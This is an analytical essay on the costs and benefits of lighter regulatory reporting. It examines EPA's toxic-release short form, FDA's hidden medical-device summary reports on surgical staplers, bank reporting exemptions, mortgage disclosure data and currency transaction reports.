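The lower cobalt score wouldn't have changed the city's decision, because Louisville investigated anything that scored 500 or more. But copper's score would have fallen from 2,612 to 325 and boron trifluoride's from 1,890 to zero, so the scores would have given the city no reason to investigate either. A score of 500 doesn't show that anyone is in danger, and an investigation might have found nothing, but the city might never have checked.

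### The case for the rule

EPA replied to GAO that the rule excused no plant from reporting, so people would still know which plants handled which chemicals and that the amounts were under the limit. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a nearby plant releases more than a tonne of a solvent. EPA also pointed out that it had analysed the effects by zip code and by plant before finishing the rule, and had tightened its proposal as a result.

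EPA noted that officials and the public could find information on hazardous air pollutants in its National Emissions Inventory, which has broader coverage. This is a fair point, but EPA compiles the inventory only every three years, and according to GAO, EPA's air office used the toxic-release reports to help fill in the inventory's missing data.

EPA argued that the rule would reduce pollution because plants would cut their releases to qualify for the shorter form. Some plants just above 2,000 pounds might do so. But under the new rule, a plant releasing 400 pounds could release 1,900 without having to state the amount. GAO made the same objection, using the example of a plant that released 100 pounds and treated 400, which could now release all 500 and keep the short form. However, the old limit already allowed this because it counted all waste together. Neither side had evidence about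 which response would be more common. GAO suggested that EPA could have checked whether plants polluted less after the agency introduced Form A in 1995.

The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which had proposed wider use of the short form, commissioned the Pechan study. The study's strength is that it examined how people used the data. E.H. Pechan & Associates took 17 uses from comments by the rule's opponents and estimated the effect on each if every eligible plant switched to the short form. They found no significant effect on 16 of them and couldn't determine the effect on the remaining one, in Louisville.

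Several of the examples opponents gave against the change were weak. Delaware had used the inventory to find a dioxin problem, but dioxins were exempt from the change. A Minneapolis neighbourhood had used it to press a factory to cut its toluene releases, but that factory was far too large to qualify for the short form. Firefighters said they used it to prepare for chemical fires, but fire departments get information on what chemicals are stored and where from a separate programme covering about 550,000 sites. In Memphis, campaigners published a list of the ten biggest polluters. The proposal would have removed 417 pounds of the 9 million on that list.

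The study is less convincing where it assumes that losing a small share of the reported pounds would have little effect on decisions. Arizona had used the reports to choose 23 industries for new air pollution controls, and it included one of them because of a single plant that would have become eligible for the short form. The consultants argued that the controls would rarely affect that industry anyway. Washington State feared that 15 per cent of the plants in its pollution-prevention programme would drop out. The consultants confirmed the percentage but replied that the state could choose to include plants that filed the short form. So in at least two cases besides Louisville, officials might have made a different choice or would have had to change their methods. The final rule was tighter than the proposal and kept almost 60 per cent of the release data that the proposal would have removed,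 so its effects would have been smaller.

The 17 examples also came from people who wanted to show that the inventory had achieved something, and such examples tend to involve large polluters. The examples are therefore weak evidence about uses that depend on small releases, such as research into local patterns of disease.

### What the rule saved

EPA estimated that the rule would save 123,404 hours a year, worth $5.9 million, if plants switched to the shorter form in every newly eligible case. This would cut the hours that plants spent on the inventory by about 3 per cent and save just under $900 for each eligible plant.

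GAO thought even this savings estimate was probably too high. The official estimate was that a repeat filer spent 24.6 hours on the calculations and paperwork for each Form R on an ordinary chemical. A later engineering analysis for EPA timed the form item by item and put the total at 7 hours. Using that analysis would have cut the estimated savings by about a quarter. A plant also has to estimate its releases before it knows whether it can use the short form, so switching doesn't save all of that work.

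The budget office defended the higher estimates. It had approved a 59 per cent cut in the previous official estimate, when EPA wanted 73 per cent, although GAO's draft had described this as increasing EPA's figures. The office objected that EPA was asking for a much lower estimate without having changed the forms. Outside reviewers also thought the engineering analysis assumed plants were better organised than they are and allowed too little time for many tasks. The true saving is therefore uncertain, and so was its importance to plants. Supporters of the rule told EPA that the relief would be significant, especially for small plants. EPA also called the reduction significant, but accepted that the savings might not matter much to every eligible plant.

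EPA had already reduced plants' reporting burden without losing any data. Its free software, which guided plants through the forms, had cut the time spent on the main paperwork by an estimated 15 per cent, saving about $11.7 million a year, roughly twice the rule's projected savings. GAO's best argument against the rule may be that EPA had a better way to reduce the burden.

EPA estimated that the rule saved about $500 for each detailed report that a plant no longer sent. That saving was worthwhile if a year's figures for one chemical at one plant were worth less than $500 in total to everyone who might use them. Neither EPA nor GAO estimated that value.

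### How many plants switched

GAO counted the reports that plants could move to the short form, but acknowledged that many plants wouldn't switch. Under the old limit, plants had used the short form for only 54 per cent of the reports that seemed to qualify. Some used the longer Form R to publicize their efforts to prevent pollution, some used it to keep track of their own materials, and some didn't want neighbours to assume that they released the maximum the short form allowed. Others may not have qualified, because plants that handled more than a million pounds of the chemical couldn't use the short form. Form R doesn't ask for that amount, so its data can't show which plants this ruled out.

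EPA later gave the trade magazine *C&EN* figures for the first year under the rule. According to *EPA Streamlining TRI Data Companies provide less information* (2008), use of the short form rose by 13 per cent between the 2005 and 2006 reports. If that percentage refers to the number of forms, the increase was about 1,400 forms. The table compares this with the increase that the eligibility counts implied.

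| | Extra short forms | Share of 2005 Form Rs | Rise in short-form use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every eligible form switches (GAO's count) | 22,200 | 28% | about 200% |
| Every newly eligible form switches | 11,700 | 15% | about 105% |
| 54% of newly eligible forms switch | 6,300 | 8% | about 57% |
| Reported change in the first year | 1,400 | 2% | 13% |

The reported increase of 1,400 was about one-sixteenth of GAO's maximum and less than a quarter of what would have been expected from the earlier rate of use. It may still overstate the rule's effect. EPA thought it reasonable to assume that the rule caused some of the increase, but noted that plants could also have reduced their releases enough to qualify for the shorter form.

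One year of data is a weak test of the rule. EPA published it in late December 2006 and the first reports were due by July 1, 2007, so plants had about six months to learn about the change and decide whether to switch. More might have switched later. But a low rate of switching reduces the savings as well as the loss of information. If plants switched only an eighth of the newly eligible forms, they saved roughly an eighth of the $5.9 million. The rule's supporters can't cite the low rate as evidence that it did little harm and also claim the full savings.

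Congress ended the rule before its longer-term effect could become clear. A spending act of March 11, 2009 nullified it, and EPA restored the old requirements on April 27. The higher limits had applied to two rounds of reports, for 2006 and 2007. GAO credits the reversal in large part to its own work. Its findings featured in the debate, but senators from both parties had written to EPA with serious concerns in November 2005, before GAO began its audit. The reversal shows that Congress thought the data worth keeping, but not that losing it had harmed anyone.

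An audit of eligibility can show where information could be lost. GAO could name the counties, chemicals and plants because it had the long forms, and it could do this before most of the damage, if there was any, had happened. The count gives an upper limit on the loss if plants go on as before. It doesn't show how many companies will use an exemption or whether an official would have acted on the missing figures. GAO also asked the 51 state coordinators to forecast how the higher limit would affect the information available to the public. Of these, 23 thought it would do harm, 15 expected no effect, and 13 were unsure or didn't answer.

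It also can't settle EPA's claim that the rule would encourage plants to pollute less, because plants that switched to the shorter form no longer reported the amounts needed to check it. Reversing the rule may have recovered some of these amounts. Form R includes the previous year's totals, so plants that returned to it for their 2008 reports should have supplied their 2007 figures too. A researcher could compare those figures with the plants' last Form R reports from before the rule to see whether releases had moved towards 2,000 pounds.

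## Archives opened later: summary reports of medical device failures

GAO could only estimate what officials and the public might lose from a shorter form. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let medical device manufacturers keep millions of reports out of its public database for two decades, then put those reports online in June 2019, so anyone can now compare what FDA knew with what the public could see at the time. FDA still received a record of each event while the public usually received none, whereas the toxic-release rule kept the same details from both officials and the public.

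### How manufacturers report failures

A manufacturer must tell FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. It normally has 30 days to report either. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, usually with a written account of what happened.

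By the late 1990s, the FDA was struggling to read all the reports of medical device failures it received. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, described the problem in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 investigation by KFF Health News. After scandals over under-reporting, manufacturers became liable to criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month. About 15 people reviewed them. Many reports were so alike that Kessler called the work "mind-numbing".

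FDA responded with the Alternative Summary Reporting Program, which began in 1997. A manufacturer could ask for an exemption covering well-known problems with a particular device. With the exemption, it sent FDA a spreadsheet, usually every quarter, instead of individual public reports. At first the spreadsheets grouped events by device, but from October 1999 FDA asked for a separate line for each event.

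According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, each line of a summary report gave the manufacturer and model, the date the company learned of the event, whether it was an injury or a malfunction, and codes for the type of fault. The reports had no column for a written account, and most manufacturers didn't have to give the date of the event. An official could see that one model had jammed 400 times in a quarter, but not what the surgeons were doing when it jammed. Companies still had to report deaths individually, except for certain sudden deaths among people who had had an artificial heart valve for at least five years.

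### What the archive contained

In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019), Jeff Shuren, the FDA's head of devices, counted 108 exemptions since 1997. The archive has more than six million records but covers fewer events, because some records only update earlier ones. KFF Health News put the number of injuries and malfunctions at 5.7 million.

Manufacturers filed about 431,000 of these reports in 2014. FDA's public files for that year contain about 864,000 device records, so roughly a third of the combined total bypassed the public database. This share is approximate because one public report can involve several devices. The annual number of these reports rose to about 481,000 by 2017, and KFF Health News counted at least 1.1 million events from 2016 onwards.

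FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017 and made companies that were still exempt publish a companion report with each quarter's total. Even so, it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. About four in five of these reports concerned injuries, which were more than minor faults, though FDA may have understood them well.

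### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts through tissue and seals it with staples in one movement. If it cuts a major blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when a stapler locked up. He searched the public database for similar cases and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

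For 2016, the public database listed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions, while FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the programme. The figure of 84 understates the public record. FDA explained in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019) that companies had filed most of their public reports under a separate code for the staples, though it blamed many of those problems on the staplers. It had received more than 41,000 individual reports under the two codes in a little over seven years, and a surgeon who searched only for staplers would have missed most of them.

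FDA later released totals showing nearly 110,000 reports on staplers and staples from 2011 to 2018. More than 56,000 of them came through the programme, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The public database therefore had slightly less than half of the reports, which is a serious gap but far more than the 1 per cent that the 2016 figures imply. The table combines FDA's counts of individual reports with the full totals from ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*.

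| | Individual public reports, January 2011 to March 2018 | All reports, 2011 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | over 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | over 32,000 | 98,404 |

The second column covers nine more months, so the difference between the columns doesn't exactly measure what the programme hid. But outsiders clearly missed mainly malfunctions, since the public database included the deaths and most of the serious injuries. Kwazneski's survey suggests that surgeons already knew staplers could fail. They had much less chance of finding out how, and how often, a particular model failed.

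The gap also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, described as the market leader, used exemptions for its staplers until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it never had one. Medtronic's public reports of staple malfunctions and injuries rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. The end of the exemption explains that rise much better than a sudden drop in quality. Before then, a hospital comparing the two companies could have seen Ethicon's malfunctions but only some of Medtronic's. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports on a competitor's product and leave out reports held elsewhere.

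### Whether FDA used the reports

There is some evidence that FDA staff looked at what they received. S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, published an article in 2004 that drew on the programme's data. She found more than 5,100 reports of stapler malfunctions or injuries in the first 28 months, and wrote that the 112 deaths in the public reports from 1994 to 2001 were a "reason for concern". When a company's spreadsheet included events that its exemption didn't cover, FDA usually asked for individual reports, and it withdrew the exemptions of some companies that kept including such events.

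But fifteen years after Brown's article, staplers were still in FDA's lowest-risk class, along with tongue depressors and bandages. A company could sell a new model without FDA review. FDA wrote to doctors about the dangers on March 8, 2019, the day after KFF Health News published its investigation. According to RAPS's *FDA flags 41,000 adverse event reports*, the agency was still analysing the summary reports then.

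In April FDA proposed moving staplers for internal use into a higher-risk class, and in May its panel of outside experts unanimously agreed. The change took effect in October 2021 with FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021). Manufacturers now need FDA's clearance before they sell a new model. They must also test how well the staples form and warn surgeons against using the device on the aorta.

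The timing suggests that publicity pushed FDA to act, but doesn't prove it. FDA said it had already been assessing stapler reports and had warned of the risks before. The detailed proposal came less than seven weeks after the investigation, which would have been very fast if FDA hadn't already started work on it.

FDA also supported its April proposal without the hidden summary reports, using individual reports, 168 recalls and published research. In a review of 30 clinical studies, the median share of patients affected by a stapler malfunction was 1.8 per cent. All of this evidence was public, because FDA may rely only on publicly available evidence when it moves a device to another class. Keeping the summary reports from the public therefore limited FDA's own use of them, at least until it released the figures for the panel in May.

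This makes it hard to blame the programme for the delay. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit group, was surprised that FDA hadn't reclassified staplers "a long time ago", since it had the 56,000 extra reports all along. But its public database also held reports of 366 deaths. If those didn't prompt FDA to act, written accounts of another 56,000 malfunctions probably wouldn't have.

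FDA's Shuren defended the programme by arguing that it let staff deal quickly with well-understood events, many already described on product labels, and concentrate on new dangers. Kessler had made a similar case for the spreadsheets, which he thought would let reviewers spot new problems or a sudden rise in old ones. This is plausible, because fifteen people can't read thousands of near-identical reports a month with much care. If it worked, though, FDA should have been able to point to hazards that staff caught because they had more time, and Shuren gave no examples in his statement.

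The defence also depends on a well-known problem staying the same. A spreadsheet can show that misfires have doubled, but it's much less likely to show that half of them now have a different cause, because the codes describe the type of fault and leave out the circumstances.

### What everyone else lost

Matthew Baretich, an engineer who helps hospitals choose equipment, regularly scanned the public reports but had never heard of the summary reports. When FDA announced that it would release them, he said that in the past he might have found nothing about a device and "thought there was not a problem". The experts at ECRI, a device-safety non-profit, didn't know about the programme either, and neither did Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner.

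The database omitted most malfunctions of some devices, and people using it couldn't allow for this because they didn't know that anything was missing. FDA could have fixed much of this by publishing a list of the exempted devices, as Kessler said it did when the programme was small. By 2018 a journalist who wanted the underlying reports had to file a freedom-of-information request, and FDA estimated that one such request would take 22 months.

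FDA said it didn't publish the reports because their format didn't fit the MAUDE database. But in 2019 it posted them on its website as files that anyone can open in a spreadsheet or database program, which it could have done in any earlier year. The savings for manufacturers and FDA staff came from replacing individual reports with spreadsheets. Keeping the spreadsheets private was a separate decision that added little to those savings, so the efficiency argument doesn't justify it.

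FDA's own advisers didn't always see exempted reports either. In February 2019 officials showed an expert panel 476 adverse events from 2017 involving a type of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs. They didn't mention nearly 12,000 injury reports that eight mesh manufacturers had filed in 2017 under a different exemption, which covered claims made in lawsuits. FDA said those reports lacked the detail needed to judge whether they were relevant. It later ordered manufacturers to stop selling that type of mesh, so the omission doesn't seem to have changed the result.

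### What the archive can't settle

The archive shows which reports FDA had by a given quarter, so the agency can't claim it didn't know about them. Researchers can also use the archive to measure how much the public database left out, but not how dangerous a device was, because the files don't record how often doctors used the device. Ten thousand malfunctions would be alarming in 50,000 operations but much less so in five million. FDA also warns that a report doesn't prove the device caused the event.

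The archive also can't show that a surgeon with better information would have chosen differently, and KFF Health News doesn't identify a patient whom the missing reports would have saved. In the clinical studies that FDA reviewed, about three-quarters of stapler malfunctions had no major consequences for the patient. Some surgeons might reasonably have kept using staplers, which shorten operations, even after seeing the full figures.

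If FDA had told manufacturers to stop reporting well-known malfunctions altogether, it would have had no files to publish in 2019, and there would probably have been no scandal. Archives are therefore good evidence about cuts that hide reports from the public, but almost useless for studying cuts that also stop reports from reaching the regulator.

### The replacement

When FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions in June 2019, it had already started another summary reporting program. Congress had told it in 2007 to accept quarterly summaries of malfunctions for many lower-risk devices. FDA continued to require individual reports while it ran a pilot, then agreed with the industry in 2017 to simplify reporting. The resulting Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program began in August 2018. It covers more than 5,600 types of device, including some high-risk ones such as heart stents and mechanical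 heart valves, and companies can join without asking permission.

FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) corrects several weaknesses of the old rules. Companies may summarise only malfunctions and must report every serious injury individually. Each summary covers one combination of brand, model and type of fault. It must state the number of events and describe them in about as much detail as an individual report would. FDA publishes the summaries in MAUDE.

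Companies must also go back to individual reports when a malfunction may be less routine than it looked:

- FDA generally excludes a type of device for its first two years, when it wants prompt and detailed reports.
- A company must individually report the first case of any kind of malfunction that it hasn't reported for that device before.
- If a fault leads to urgent action or a recall to reduce a health risk, individual reporting resumes until FDA considers the matter closed.
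- If the company learns that a summarised malfunction seriously injured someone, it must file an individual report within 30 days and reduce the total in the summary by one.

FDA expected the scheme to cut the number of reports that manufacturers send by about two-thirds (Mulero, 2018, *FDA Extends Malfunction Summary Reporting Program to Combo Products*). The main loss is time, because a company that learns of a malfunction on April 1 can wait until July 31 to report it, four months later instead of one. One database entry may also now represent hundreds of malfunctions, so anyone who counts entries without adding up the totals inside them will underestimate how often devices fail.

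Shuren said the pilot had demonstrated the scheme's value to public health. On its current page about the scheme, *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, FDA says it believes the scheme will improve monitoring, but gives no figures on hazards that staff found sooner or missed. The design is clearly better than the old one, but eight years after the scheme began, it is still not known whether officials catch more problems.

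FDA kept some private channels open in 2019, including the exemption for lawsuits and another for data from patient registries. One manufacturer had used the registry exemption to report as many as 347 deaths in a single filing.

### Gaps under the ordinary rules

Some malfunctions go unreported even under the full rules, so any loss from summary reporting has to be judged against that incomplete record. At the stapler panel in 2019, MedTech Dive reported, the transplant surgeon Alexander Krupnick admitted that when a device malfunctioned he had sometimes chosen to "chew out" the company's sales representative instead of telling FDA. The company should then have assessed the complaint and reported it if necessary, but it could do so only if the representative passed the complaint on.

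Reports that do arrive are often late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 13.6 per cent missed the 30-day deadline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. The share rises to nearly a third when it includes reports with missing or invalid dates, which nobody can check against the deadline. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025), 9.1 per cent arrived after more than 180 days.

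A quarterly summary sent on time would have reached FDA sooner than those reports, which made up about one in eleven of the total. A regulator can therefore wait longer under a strict deadline that companies miss than under a looser one they meet. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 per cent of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, so FDA could get many of its warnings earlier by enforcing the existing rules against a few companies.

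## Statistical studies: lighter reporting by banks

FDA's archive can't show how a reporting cut changes behaviour. For that, researchers need to compare similar firms under different rules. They can do this with American banks, because Congress and the regulators tend to exempt only banks below a certain size.

### The 2006 exemption for bank holding companies

Economists call the usual method difference in differences. Suppose a government exempts small banks from a report, and their average share price then falls from $20 to $17. The exemption may not be the cause, because all bank shares may have fallen. If shares in slightly larger banks, which still have to report, fell from $20 to $18, a researcher would attribute $2 of the small banks' fall to general conditions and the other $1 to the exemption. This works only if the two groups' share prices would have moved together without the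 exemption. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the prices moved together before the change.

Emilio Bisetti's *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (2024) applies this method to bank holding companies, which own or control one or more banks. Those with assets above $150 million had to send the Federal Reserve a detailed quarterly statement on the whole group, plus separate statements on the parent company and on non-bank subsidiaries. In March 2006 the Fed raised the threshold to $500 million. This let about 1,400 companies, a quarter of the total but with only 5 per cent of the industry's assets, file a short statement on the parent alone. The group statement now runs to 65 pages and the short one to 8.

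The Fed used the group statements to compare companies, draw up watch lists and decide when to send examiners. It could still see the banks inside each group because they kept filing their own quarterly reports. But Bisetti shows that adding up those reports gives a partial and sometimes distorted picture of the group.

He compared 91 publicly traded companies that were exempted with 97 that had $500 million to $850 million in assets, from 2004 to 2007. Companies couldn't shrink to qualify, because the Fed proposed the change in November 2005 and based eligibility on their size that June.

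After the change, the market value of the exempted companies' shares fell by about 7 per cent relative to book value, compared with the other group. That was about $4 million for the average company and $350 million in total. Tobin's q, which here compares the market value of a company's shares plus its debts with the book value of its assets, fell less, by 1 per cent, because banks fund themselves mostly with debt.

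Investors marked these companies down even though a shorter form should have saved them money. Bisetti's explanation is that the Fed had been doing some of the monitoring that shareholders would otherwise have had to do themselves. The exempted companies' spending on auditors, consultants and other advisers rose by 25 per cent, or about $43,000 a quarter. He also found that from 2006 to 2014, banks in groups just under $500 million were more likely than banks in groups just over it to set aside too little for bad loans, which makes profits look better. This gap roughly doubled during the financial crisis.

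The main result passes several good tests. The two groups' valuations moved together before 2006. The effect is larger among companies close to the $500 million line, and it disappears when Bisetti tests a false line of $300 million or $1 billion, or a false date for the change a year earlier or later.

The size of the loss is less certain. Capital requirements for small banks were changing at about the same time, although Bisetti tests for this and thinks it is unlikely to explain the loss. The extra fees account for 38 per cent of the loss by one of his estimates and 11 per cent by another. The change in bad-loan accounting appears only in the longer comparison, not immediately after the exemption, so other differences between banks above and below $500 million could have contributed to it.

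### Fewer reports or less attention

Some exempted companies kept sending the full statements voluntarily, and they lost just as much value as the others. Bisetti concludes that the Fed had reduced its scrutiny of every company below the reporting threshold, including those that still sent full statements. His study is therefore better evidence about the effects of weaker supervision than of missing data. It also suggests that moving a reporting threshold can change where officials spend their time, so a regulator may overlook a company that still files everything.

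Bisetti found no change in the exempted companies' risk-taking, growth, leverage or capital. They became less profitable than the others but were no more likely to fail in the following years. This is the best evidence in the study that the cut did little harm to the financial system. But failures are rare, and a comparison of fewer than 200 companies could easily miss a modest increase in failures.

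Examiners also had to visit as often as before. Bisetti cites studies by Gopalan and colleagues and by Kandrac and Schlusche, which found that on-site supervision reduces risk-taking, leverage and failures. Together with his own results, these findings suggest that examiners' visits do more to keep banks safe than paperwork does.

The Fed raised the threshold again in 2015 and 2018, but it relaxed capital rules for small banks in the same period, so the effect of lighter reporting is hard to isolate. Bisetti still finds that the companies hardest for outsiders to understand lost value. Srivastav and Vallascas, whom he cites, found that the 2015 capital changes increased lending, a benefit that any assessment of the whole reform would have to count.

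### The shorter Call Report

American banks file a Call Report on their finances every quarter. The report's uses include deciding what examiners should focus on and calculating what each bank pays for deposit insurance, according to the federal deposit insurer (FDIC, 2025).

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the bank regulators, introduced a shorter version of the Call Report in March 2017. According to the FFIEC's *New Streamlined Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report)* (2016), about 5,200 banks could use it, all with less than $1 billion in assets and no foreign offices. The form shrank from 85 pages to 61 and lost about 950 of its nearly 2,400 items, though a new schedule replaced some of them with a few broader questions. Banks could report about 100 of the remaining items less often. They had to report details of their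 loans to small businesses and farms twice a year instead of four times.

The regulators chose the cuts by surveying their own staff nine times about which items they used. The first three surveys shaped the 2017 form. Federal Register's *Reduced Reporting for Covered Depository Institutions* (2019) gives the principles they followed. An item should serve a long-term regulatory or public purpose, be as useful as possible with as little burden as practicable, and not be readily available elsewhere. The regulators also kept the power to make a particular bank file the longer form. This procedure is much better than setting a percentage and looking for forms to cut, because it starts with the people who read the forms.

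The Federal Reserve estimated that the 2017 changes would save the banks reporting to it 19,437 of their 197,637 reporting hours a year, or about 10 per cent. That total includes banks too large for the short form, so eligible banks probably saved a larger share. But FinPro (2026), a consultancy, quotes the small banks' trade association as saying that the deleted items "did not apply to most community banks" and that the relief was therefore not significant. Deleting questions about derivatives, for example, saves almost no work for a bank that never trades them, and the regulator loses almost no information until the bank starts trading them.

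In 2019 the regulators extended the short form to most banks with less than $5 billion in assets and removed more items from the first- and third-quarter reports. They excluded banks with foreign offices and some complex banks, whose activities needed closer monitoring. The proposal drew 1,018 comments, of which 997 followed one of two templates. Most commenters wanted deeper cuts. A few worried about the loss of public data, because analysts would have to get the information from each bank.

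A researcher following credit to small businesses now gets data from these banks only twice a year, so a sudden fall in lending may take an extra quarter to appear. It's hard to tell whether supervisors have missed a bank in trouble. The staff surveys don't show this, because they covered what people used before the cut.

The regulators are considering going further. In December 2025 they asked people who prepare or use the Call Report 21 questions about it, including which items take the most time and whether more banks should qualify for the short form (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Any change would need a separate proposal.

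FinPro, a consultancy, polled bankers at two of its webinars and found overwhelming support for providing more Call Report data in return for shorter examinations with fewer examiners on site. The webinar audience isn't a representative sample, but the result suggests that these banks may mind examinations more than the Call Report. The trade could leave supervisors worse off if Bisetti is right that reports can't replace visits.

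### Mortgage data from small lenders

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, lenders report details of mortgage applications and loans, which regulators use to look for discrimination. At the start of 2018, the number of items rose from 21 to 48. The additions included credit scores, interest rates and borrowers' debts relative to their incomes. In May 2018, Congress excused many small lenders from reporting any of the 27 new items except the applicant's age.

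The exemption covers banks and credit unions that made fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages, or fewer than 500 open-end loans such as home-equity credit lines, in each of the previous two years. Banks with poor ratings for serving their communities don't qualify. Regulators had chosen which items to keep in the Call Report, but they couldn't do so here because Congress wrote the exemption into law.

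GAO's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2021) found that the exemption removed only 3 per cent of the new data in 2018 and 2019, judging by the ten items GAO could measure most reliably. The loss didn't fall disproportionately on any racial or income group. In 2019, 97 per cent of the data was available for non-Hispanic white borrowers and 99 per cent for non-Hispanic Black borrowers. The exemption therefore did very little harm to research on the national market.

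The figure is less reassuring for a regulator checking a particular lender for discrimination. In 2019, 45 per cent of the lenders in the database claimed at least one exemption, although they made only 5 per cent of the loans. Before 2018, regulators sometimes wrongly flagged a lender as high-risk because they couldn't see whether applicants' credit scores explained its refusals. They still can't see this for many exempt lenders. They can request the scores during an examination, as before, but they use the new data partly to decide which lenders to examine.

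Some places also lost more data than others, as with the toxic-release form. Most census tracts (small areas used for statistics) kept at least 91 per cent of their data, but 97 of nearly 73,000 kept less than 51 per cent. The gaps were more common in small towns and rural areas. NCRC (2022), a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, argued that the exemption made lending less transparent there.

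At least 37 per cent of the lenders that qualified for the exemption on ordinary mortgages still supplied some of the new data in 2019. Without their voluntary reports, the national loss of data would have been about 6 per cent, roughly double the actual loss. The regulators hadn't formally studied why lenders volunteered, but they suggested that some were close to the 500-loan limit and others didn't want to change their systems halfway through 2018. The share that volunteered fell by about four percentage points the next year, as one would expect if convenience was part of the reason.

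Congress also removed an item that regulators needed to enforce the exemption. To check whether a lender qualifies, they have to count its ordinary mortgages and its open-end loans separately, but exempt lenders don't have to report which type each loan is. GAO couldn't verify the eligibility of 19 per cent of reporting lenders in 2018 and 6 per cent in 2019. It advised Congress to restore the item for all lenders. As of February 2026, GAO had recorded no action by Congress, although the federal consumer finance regulator had begun sending the other regulators an annual analysis to help them check eligibility.

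### Twenty million reports of cash

The best evidence that companies file reports nobody needs comes from the American rule on large cash transactions. Banks, casinos and money-transfer firms must file a report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. These currency transaction reports depend only on the amount, unlike the suspicious-activity reports in the crying-wolf model. The threshold hasn't changed since 1972, when $10,000 was worth about $73,000 in 2023 money. Firms filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023.

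GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examined the 167 million reports that firms filed from fiscal year 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4 per cent of them through the main online portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the reports during 2023. That single-year figure doesn't show what share agencies ever opened by either route, which must be at least 5.4 per cent. Older reports had more time to be useful, and by 2023 agencies had opened 7.6 per cent of the 2014 reports through the portal.

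Opening a report is also a rough measure of using it. An officer can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or get what they need from the list of search results, which the portal doesn't count as opening a report. GAO left out intelligence agencies.

GAO recommended that FinCEN, which collects these reports too, should:

- drop items that are burdensome to complete and of little use to law enforcement;
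- simplify the rules for adding up several transactions by the same person;
- set goals for how useful the reports should be and measure progress;
- reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold or exempting more businesses.

FinCEN agreed with all four. The criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, objected that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76 per cent of law enforcement agencies also thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

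They have a point, because the size of a transaction does little to predict whether anyone will open the report. In GAO's figures, which here exclude the FBI's internal system, the rates at which reports are opened differ little by transaction size.

| Reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 | Share opened in 2023 |
|---|---|
| All reports | 2.3% |
| Under $50,000 | about 2.2% |
| Over $50,000 | just over 3.4% |
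| Food and drink shops | 1.8% |
| Restaurants and bars | 1.6% |
| Petrol stations | 1.5% |

These rates imply that reports under $50,000 made up roughly four-fifths of those that agencies opened. A threshold of $73,000 would have cut reports by at least 90 per cent, but it would also have removed most of those that agencies opened. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65 per cent of the reports filed in 2023.

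Exempting low-risk businesses looks better than raising the threshold. The three types of business in the table account for about 15 per cent of all reports and 10 per cent of those opened. The tax investigators who opposed a higher threshold supported wider exemptions for established restaurants and petrol stations. The saving would be smaller, but so would the share of lost reports that officers use.

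GAO could make this comparison only because many reports include a code for the customer's industry. Yet an estimated 75 per cent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use that code, so it is an obvious candidate for deletion under the first recommendation. FinCEN should finish deciding which businesses to exempt before it drops the code. As with the mortgage data, an item that few investigators need may still be useful for managing the reporting system.

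### What an unopened report is worth

Most agencies use these reports as a database. Investigators search it for a suspect's name, and an estimated 47 per cent of agencies do this in every investigation or prosecution. Nobody can know in 2014 whose name an investigator will search for in 2023. The system had to collect some of the 95 per cent of reports that nobody opened in order to have the other 5 per cent available, so the low rate isn't by itself evidence that it collects too much. The low rate would be a good reason to cut reporting if officials could tell in advance which reports they won't need.

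The cost of filing these reports may be reasonable. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that a report costs about $3.40 to file, which comes to roughly $63 for each one that an agency opened through the portal. Some banks put the cost at between $10 and $81 a report, and at $81 the cost per opened report is $1,500. Customers also lose some privacy, because the government holds personal details of millions of people who did nothing wrong.

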